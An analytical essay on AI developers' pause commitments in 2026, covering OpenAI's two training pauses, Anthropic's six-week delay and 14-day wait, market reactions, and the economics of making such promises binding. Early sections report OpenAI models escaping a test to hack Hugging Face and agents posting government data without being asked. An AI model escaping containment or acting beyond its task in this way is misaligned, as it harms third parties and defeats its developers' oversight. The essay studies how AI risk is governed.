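Nine months after removing its pause commitment, Anthropic delayed training its next model, although no published promise seems to have required this. By then OpenAI had halted some of its training twice, and the heads of the four largest developers had all said publicly that AI should advance more slowly. Some of these announcements described work that had already stopped, and others contained no commitments.

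### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, apparently to get material to help them complete the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Soon afterwards, OpenAI found early evidence that a different model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

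On 18 August OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and used the time to strengthen its test environments and monitoring. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs produced more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It gave no end date for this delay.

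According to Fortune (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level, and this was the company's first pause for safety reasons. It may therefore be the best example so far of a published pause commitment having an effect. But the Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI a strong reason to stop even without a promise. Fortune (2026) also reported that by early September the company was releasing Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. As OpenAI applied it, the commitment gave the company only a few weeks to add safeguards.

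### The statements of 12 September

In the second week of September, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company could coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with rival developers, though agreement might be hard to reach. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links this change of tone to resignations and public warnings by AI researchers. OpenAI had also stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan because customers were using so much computing power. A company in that position sacrifices less when it cuts back on training, since it can use the spare chips to serve customers.

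Altman had named no partner, date or length. On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies had to improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The plan had three parts:

1. Companies would admit outside evaluators with the kind of access employees have.
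2. Democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of AI.
3. The United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now runs xAI, agreed within about an hour, and that Altman followed at 12:30 p.m. New York time. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

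Anthropic backed its statement with one specific commitment, to admit the evaluators whether or not its rivals did. The other three leaders endorsed slowing down but gave no target speed or way of measuring it. Their promises are close to cheap talk, because nobody could show that they had been broken. Berkowitz questioned whether the companies even agreed on what "slow" meant.

The companies also had a motive to make these announcements whether or not they meant them. Midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to act, and Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

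David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their talk of slowing down was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks had spent the day promoting the argument that a slowdown would help China catch up. If he criticized the companies for failing to slow down, that would therefore be an inconsistency cost, because he did not want the policy. But an opponent of a slowdown has little reason to do more than embarrass a company that does not slow down.

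### OpenAI's second pause

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways while searching federal government websites. In one case they collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. Hours later the company said it had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so the companies had little reason to expect him to force a longer pause.

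On 23 October OpenAI said it had resumed training after tightening security and cutting off internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October after an 11-day suspension. If those dates are right, the suspension began around 20 September, five days before OpenAI announced it, and ended three weeks before the October statement. The public had to rely on the company's account of when it began and ended.

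OpenAI did pause twice, but each pause followed an incident involving its own models. The pauses show that a developer may stop briefly when continuing looks dangerous or embarrassing. They are weaker evidence of whether it would stop for a danger that had not yet caused trouble.

### Anthropic's six weeks and 14 days

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had moved pre-training of its next model, the first stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Nolan adds that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security,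 and that more than 100 others were following.

CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei on two earlier Anthropic decisions: to postpone the general release of new models until the company could better detect misuse, and to limit its own employees' use of one model while it improved its monitoring.

The company's other new measure is a waiting period of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. This should slow recursive self-improvement a little, because Anthropic would start using each such model to develop its successor two weeks later. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and lets a government agency lengthen it. Anthropic is adopting its shorter version "as an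 experiment" and may extend it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Amodei added that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe otherwise. This is also a promise to pause, but only a change in Anthropic's own beliefs would trigger it.

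On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Greg Brockman, who wrote it, also thought it was imperative to keep building smarter AI.

### Who could notice a breach

Anthropic's evaluators now include METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models; SecureBio, which works on biological risks; and the consultancy Accenture. They have more access than outsiders had when judging the September statements.

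| Announcement | What would count as a breach | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The statements of 12 September | Nothing definite | Nobody |
| OpenAI's second pause | Resuming without additional safeguards | OpenAI's staff |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Starting pre-training before January | Anthropic's staff, probably the evaluators |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Using a new frontier model too early to improve later ones | Anthropic's staff, probably the evaluators |

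In November METR, one of the evaluators, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the increase due to help from AI. Anthropic had not promised any particular speed, so this was not a breach. But it might have preferred to keep the estimate quiet, because its chief executive had called for slower progress while the company's own progress was unusually fast.

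The 14-day wait is easier to check than a promise to slow down because it specifies a length. But Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier and which research aims to improve capabilities. Using a model to help fix a fault in the training software, for example, might or might not count as such research. The company could also end the experiment openly without breaking its word.

### How costly the delay was

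In signalling theory, training time that a company has already given up is a sunk cost, and by January Anthropic's whole delay will be one. On 30 November, however, at most a month of the delay had passed, because the company had planned to start in November, and the rest was a promise to wait a little longer. Keeping that promise will show that Anthropic was willing to wait in late 2026, but the lost weeks will give it no reason to delay the model after that.

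Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese rivals seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a much smaller effect. Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, models how fast AI could automate its own development. Because Anthropic's other research continued, the model implies a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

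The two estimates measure different things, because a competitor might win customers during the six weeks even if Anthropic's research hardly slowed. But if Anthropic lost little by either measure, the delay is weak evidence of its intentions. In Quek's signalling experiments, people found a small sunk cost no more convincing than a free statement.

Amodei argues that such measures also spread through recruitment. Candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies take more interest in it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger called thezvi above, likes this effect but worries that some candidates may mention the practice only to fit in. Even if candidates are sincere, the effect rewards a company for adopting a practice but does not necessarily penalise it for dropping the practice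 later, much as with the emissions targets for 2020.

### The rise in Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened on 30 November. They ended the day up 15.9%, at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). These figures are not enough to show that investors reward caution.

These are raw price changes, not abnormal returns, which researchers usually estimate using months of earlier prices. Anthropic floated on 19 November, so there were only five trading days between its first day on the market and the announcement. The shares were also volatile before the delay became public. They fell below the $83 offer price during the previous week and closed that Friday at $91.88, a recovery of more than 10% within days.

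If the shares typically move by 5% a day, a move of 7% or more in either direction would happen by chance about one day in six, so the opening rise means very little. A rise of 15.9% would be very rare, which suggests that investors were reacting to news.

Investors had other news to consider, however. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, although some experts thought the claims were exaggerated. Some investors may have bought shares because they believed the rumours. Others may have feared a security disaster and been relieved when Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The essay also proposed laws that would bind Anthropic's rivals. Investors might also have taken the delay as a sign that the company was far enough ahead to delay without losing its lead.

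The rise makes it unlikely that investors saw a six-week delay as a serious loss, since whatever pleased them that day outweighed any loss they expected. Under the rule that a company keeps its promise when p × a > c, this is a hint that c, the cost of keeping the promise, was low for a delay of this length. The rise is not evidence about a, the penalty for breaking a promise, because Anthropic had not broken one that day. We also can't extrapolate from six weeks to a year-long pause, during which rivals could release several generations of models.

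### Is six weeks enough?

Lifland welcomed the announcement as a step in the right direction but thought it far too small. The AI Futures Project estimated how much each waiting period would delay two milestones if companies kept to it throughout the coming acceleration:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
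| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians come from a model with very uncertain inputs, and the longer wait assumes that companies apply it to every small improvement from January 2027. The ranking is more reliable than the numbers. In this model, a two-week wait that Anthropic kept repeating would matter more than a single six-week delay to pre-training.

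Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a simpler calculation. If AI needs six more generations to escape human control, and progress stops completely during each wait, Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay that point by 84 days, and the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants in law would delay it by 360 to 540. Häggström's main complaint was that Anthropic would not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors had to do the same. The difference between 14 days and 60 roughly measures how much less Anthropic will give up alone.

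Anthropic has a reason for that difference. If it waits 90 days per model and its rivals do not, it may fall behind without making the world much safer. A voluntary joint promise could help, but such promises can unravel quickly once members start to leave, as the banks' net-zero alliance did. These problems are the best argument for putting the waiting period into law.

Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, and argued in September that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. Lifland thinks that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly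 if negotiations failed. A long pause would require a far greater sacrifice than Anthropic's delay, and Beijing could hardly miss the signal.

Anthropic will next decide in January whether to start training or extend the delay. It has said the decision depends on whether it is satisfied with its own progress, so starting on time would not break any promise, even if critics think it has achieved little.

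## What made promises hold, and how a pause commitment compares

Anthropic's decision in January will test a promise that delayed it by six weeks. A commitment to pause for as long as a danger lasts would require far more of a developer. The corporate promises in earlier sections give some idea of how well it would hold.

| Promise | Was a breach easy to see? | Who could punish it? | Legal lock | Cost of keeping it | Outcome |
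|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions targets for 2020 | No | Investors, raters | None | Varied | 633 firms met them, 88 failed, 320 stopped reporting |
| BP: 40% less oil and gas | Yes | Shareholders, who disagreed | None | High | Dropped |
| BP: climate reporting | Yes | Shareholders | 75% vote needed to end it | Low | Held |
| Banks' net-zero alliance | Leaving was, lending was not | Campaigners, depositors | None | Low, then legal and political risk | Closed after four years |
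| Target: diversity goals | Yes | Customers | None | Low, then government threats | Dropped |
| Costco: diversity programme | Yes | Customers | None | Same threats as Target | Held |
| Amazon soy moratorium | Yes | Foreign buyers, campaigners | None | Low, then loss of tax breaks | Held for almost 20 years, then collapsed |
| Cage-free eggs | Yes | Campaigners | Laws in some US states | Modest in the West, higher in Asia | Mostly held in the West |
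| Responsible Care | No | Almost nobody | None | Unclear | Little sign of less pollution |
| OpenAI: a fifth of its computing power | No | Staff | None | High | Broken |
| OpenAI: nonprofit control | Yes | Two attorneys general | Charity law | Modest | Held, with changes |
| Google: no AI for weapons | Yes | Staff | None | Lost military work | Dropped |
| AI developers' pause pledges | Rewriting was, a breach would not be | Staff, allies, officials | None | Small so far, possibly huge | Weakened or removed |

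The cases are a small, non-random sample. Many attracted journalists or researchers because something went wrong, so promises that firms kept without fuss are probably missing. The cases also differ in several ways at once. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, more than the number of cases, so the table can't isolate the effect of any one feature. It can still rule out some simple explanations.

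### Four explanations

Publicity alone does not hold a company to its word. Anyone could see when BP raised its output goal, when Target ended its diversity goals and when Google dropped its ban on weapons work, and none of the three restored its promise. Of the eight promises with a plain "yes" in the second column, only four still stand. But secrecy does seem to do harm. Only staff could see that OpenAI was not meeting its computing pledge, and the soy moratorium had no detectable effect where nobody could trace a breach to a farm. Most promises probably need some visibility, but 633 companies reported meeting their 2020 targets when hardly anyone was watching.

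An audience's organisation explains little about whether a promise holds unless one also knows what the audience wants and what it can withhold. The cage-free campaigners are the best example of an organised audience that gets results. Elliott, the hedge fund, was also organised, but it wanted BP to produce more oil. The Trump administration, Texas officials and the soy farmers' allies in Mato Grosso all worked against promises, and they had power over contracts or taxes, which campaigners lacked. Target's critics began their boycott after the company had dropped its goals, and shoppers later came back even though the goals had not been restored.

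Both promises that depended on a legal lock held. BP's management could not win the votes it needed to end its reporting duties, and two attorneys general helped keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control. But these are only two cases, and both locks protected something the company could accept. No case in the table tests a lock on a promise that would cost a company billions. The law has also undermined promises more often than it has protected them. Antitrust threats, contract rules and tax laws helped end the banks' alliance, many companies' diversity goals and the soy moratorium.

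Low cost is the explanation that fits the most cases. The soy traders kept their promise while it was cheap and left within months once their tax breaks were at risk. Companies that promised cage-free eggs worldwide offer the clearest comparison, because each made the same promise everywhere and kept it mainly where the eggs were easy to find. But some commitments hold even when they are expensive. Costco kept its programme under the same threat that Target faced, and executives say they would cut useful spending to meet an earnings forecast, since investors quickly punish companies that miss one. Companies also break promises that would be cheap to keep, as when Google published a safety report weeks late and Mistral never published the framework it had promised.

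The cost explanation can also be circular. Nobody outside a company knows exactly what a promise costs it, so people may infer that keeping a promise was expensive only because the company broke it. Even so, the safest prediction from these cases is that a company will drop a promise once keeping it becomes expensive, unless it needs someone else's consent to do so.

### How a pause commitment scores

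On these measures, a pause commitment looks weak. The developer runs the tests that determine whether a model has crossed the danger threshold, and the results may be ambiguous even to the people who ran them. If the developer continues despite its commitment, it is backing in, which survey respondents punished about half as much as an empty threat, or not at all. Most developers can also rewrite the commitment without outside approval.

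The benefits of a pause go mostly to outsiders. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm have never bought anything from the developer, so they can't stop buying from it. Each developer also gives little weight to its rivals' losses when making its own decision. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal labs that choose how much computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. In the model, a catastrophe at any lab would destroy all three businesses, and a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize.

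Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, a running total that is close to the probability of catastrophe when it is small. In the main scenario, a racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if the month cuts this total by at least 8.3 points. That figure has three parts:

- 0.25 points because the lab wants its profits sooner
- 0.5 points because it ignores the losses its speed could cause the other two labs
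- 7.5 points because a delay would reduce its chance of the prize

If a rule slowed all three labs together, none would fall behind the others, and a month's delay would be worthwhile to them for a cut of only 0.25 points. The labs would still ignore everyone else's losses, so a government that counted those losses would accept the delay for an even smaller cut.

These numbers are illustrative. Gan assumed a 75% chance of catastrophe if all three labs race, and set the reward for speed at whatever level would make them spend half their computing power on research. The prize is large because of these assumptions. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the total falls from 8.3 points to 1.7, which is still about seven times what a common rule would require.

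In the same model, a lone pause might achieve little. If one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two cut theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, whereas it would fall to 6% if all three labs cut their research almost to nothing. The lab that paused would have given up most of its chance of the prize for about 27% of the risk reduction that a joint pause would bring. Gan also finds that a voluntary pledge by all three to slow down would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

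Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about restraint without a government. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one level of research and sticks to it, but in theirs, two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. When the leading firm's models get ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed rate, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

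Suppose that racing side by side raises each firm's profits by 20% a year and that safety research advances at half the racing speed. If the firms go only as fast as safety research, their profits grow by 10% a year without risk. Racing adds 10 percentage points of growth, so both firms are better off holding back if racing also brings a constant risk of disaster of more than 10% a year.

Joint restraint among AI developers can fail because one firm might gain by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. When the risk is high, the reverse is true. In between, either outcome is stable, so much depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A public promise could be most useful in this middle range, since it might persuade each firm that the other means to slow down. But restraint is harder to sustain if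 firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. AI developers use models internally before releasing them, so rivals would need some way to check a promise to slow down.

### Letting outsiders decide when to pause

A pause commitment would be stronger if an outside evaluator, rather than the developer, tested the models and announced whether one had crossed the threshold. The company could not then hide an awkward result or interpret it generously. The soy moratorium gave outsiders a similar role in identifying breaches. Amodei cites the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks as a precedent for evaluators inside AI companies.

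Anthropic itself offers a small precedent. METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument about the catastrophic risk from models that automate research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in the ways METR's updated review anticipated. This gave an outsider some influence over how the company described its risks, though not over whether it kept training.

The main weakness is that outsiders would have to judge the same ambiguous evidence, so the wording of the rule would matter as much as who applied it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Training would continue under a rule that requires a pause only when the evaluator finds the model dangerous, but it would stop under a rule that requires a pause unless the evaluator is confident the model is safe. Developers have a reason to prefer the looser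 wording, and they may also prefer evaluators who depend on them for access or money.

### Pausing only if rivals do

A developer could promise to pause on condition that its main rivals make the same promise. It would then lose much less by keeping its promise, because it would not have to give up its lead. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty agreed in 1997, had a similar condition. It could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It reached that threshold when Russia ratified, and took effect in 2005.

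The number of rivals that must join before a pledge takes effect has to be low enough to reach. If each of five rivals has an independent 80% chance of joining, at least four will join about 74% of the time, but all five will join only about a third of the time. A threshold of four, however, leaves the fifth rival free to race, much as the Kyoto Protocol took effect without the United States, which never ratified it.

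Keeping parties in an agreement is harder than getting them to join. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers agreements between states, measures their stability by how much the first country to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. A pact with frequent checks should be more stable by this measure than one whose members could cheat unnoticed for months.

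The other members also need a believable response if one breaks the pause. The natural response is to restart training, but that may be too dangerous to be a believable threat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between countries in which a race from the start of the pause would carry an 80% risk. At first, the leading country would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a rival that broke out, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. With the model's standard monitoring costs, cooperation is sustainable only from then until month 10.4. These dates depend heavily on the assumptions, but the model shows that the threat behind a conditional promise may not be credible.

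Companies that agree to slow down together may also face the same antitrust objection as the banks. Gan notes that American guidance calls for weighing the effects of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting instead of banning them outright, which leaves some room for safety standards. An agreement about the speed of research would be more open to an antitrust challenge, and Amodei thinks some forms of coordination would need government support.

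### Forfeiting money

A developer could deposit money with an outsider and forfeit the money if it broke its promise, even if nobody was angry. This is the house buyer's bet from Schelling's essay. It also resembles the recoverable deposits in Quek's experiments, which made signals more believable even when the deposits were small.

Companies already sell bonds on similar terms. The Italian energy company Enel agreed to pay investors a higher rate of interest if it missed its 2023 emissions target. It missed the target, which it blamed on government orders to burn more coal during the gas crisis, and had to pay an extra quarter of a percentage point. Survey respondents might well have accepted that excuse, but the contract did not allow for it.

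The weakness of a deposit is how large it would have to be. If a pause would cost a developer $3 billion and outsiders could prove a breach half the time, the deposit would have to exceed $6 billion, about 7% of what Anthropic raised in its IPO. That is expensive but possible. If a long pause would cost a $1 trillion company half its value, with the same chance of proving a breach, the deposit would have to exceed the value of the whole company. Forfeits could therefore support a promise to wait for weeks or months, but not a pause that threatened the business.

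The arrangement also needs someone to rule on breaches and a holder who can't be paid to cancel the deal. The buyer's bet lacked this second safeguard. A rival who stood to receive the money would have a reason to allege breaches that had not happened, so a charity or a public fund would be a safer recipient.

### Writing the promise into the charter

A forfeit makes it expensive for a company to break a promise, but management can still choose to do so. A charter provision can take that choice away. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could reassure its adversaries about AI, similarly distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", which make the feared action difficult or impossible.

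BP's shareholder resolutions are the clearest corporate precedent, because management failed to revoke them even with nearly half the votes. A similar clause at an AI company might bar the board from weakening the conditions for a pause without the consent of 75% of shareholders or of an independent trust.

But the people who would have to adopt the clause are often those who would pay for it. BP's shareholders readily accepted a duty to report, but not tighter emissions targets. Anthropic's new public shareholders bought in after the pause commitment was gone, and many probably prefer it gone. A charter also binds only one company, so it does not restrain its rivals.

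A modest version might be easier to pass. Williams and Freund suggest requiring board approval to release any model above a certain capability level, or promising a minimum amount of staff or money for safety goals. These steps would cost relatively little and outsiders could check some of them, but a board could comply with the approval rule by approving every release.

### Turning a published policy into a legal duty

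California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so violating a published policy can break the law. The state can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. New York has a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. According to Williams and Freund, both laws built on the voluntary frameworks that companies had already adopted, so the early promises influenced the law even where companies later weakened them.

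The developer still writes the policy that binds it. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, so a more ambitious promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy does not automatically become a legal duty. A legal penalty for breaking a policy gives companies another reason to promise less. A $1 million fine would also hardly influence a decision about a delay that cost $3 billion.

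Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes further duties, including regular risk reports and independent evaluators. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Courts could then still punish a careless developer that had technically followed its own policy.

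Rules about audits and evaluators may still not slow anyone down. Gan concludes that if the four layers of controls in the companies' September commitments became law, each lab would still gain as much from speed. In the model, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of every lab's computing power cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, but the labs also spend more on making their models more capable. With the same safety spending and a common limit on capability research, the chance is 4%.

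A law that directly limited speed, such as the 60- to 90-day wait Amodei wants, would therefore do more than one that enforced each company's own policy. A careful company would also lose less to its domestic rivals. The law would not bind developers abroad, though the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good anyway.

### When keeping the promise would be a mistake

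All five devices make a promise harder to abandon, even when abandoning it would be right. A developer might have to stop work on a fairly safe model while a careless rival released a dangerous one, or spend heavily on a safeguard that no longer addressed the main threat. People do sometimes keep a promise at the expense of its purpose, as when executives damage their companies to meet an earnings forecast. The faster a technology changes, the more likely a three-year-old promise is to require something foolish.

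The usual reply is to write an exit rule before anyone needs it. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed one for pause commitments. A developer could continue scaling if other developers' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including pressing hard for regulation. But it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Few companies would want to say that, which would discourage them from using the exception lightly.

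The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar rule. A country may leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must explain what those events are and give three months' notice.

A notice period would be particularly useful for a pause commitment, because developers have tended to rewrite their promises before a dangerous model arrived. The hypothetical developer in the section on safety promises rewrote its pledge, however heavy the penalty for a breach, because rewriting cost little. If any weakening took effect only after a year, the old promise would still apply when the dangerous model arrived. The developer would then keep its promise, at an expected cost of $1.5 billion, because breaking it would cost $3 billion with the heavier penalty. The notice period would have to be in a contract, a charter or a law, because a company that can edit its whole policy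 can delete the notice period too.

Exit rules also have problems. Anthropic's policy included one, but the company removed the commitment instead of waiting to use the rule. Williams and Freund point out that using the exception would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk, even if that were untrue. An outside body could decide whether the conditions for leaving had been met, but those conditions would have to be narrow enough to constrain the company. In an industry with several careless developers, a clause that applies whenever any rival lacks equivalent safeguards would apply almost all the time.
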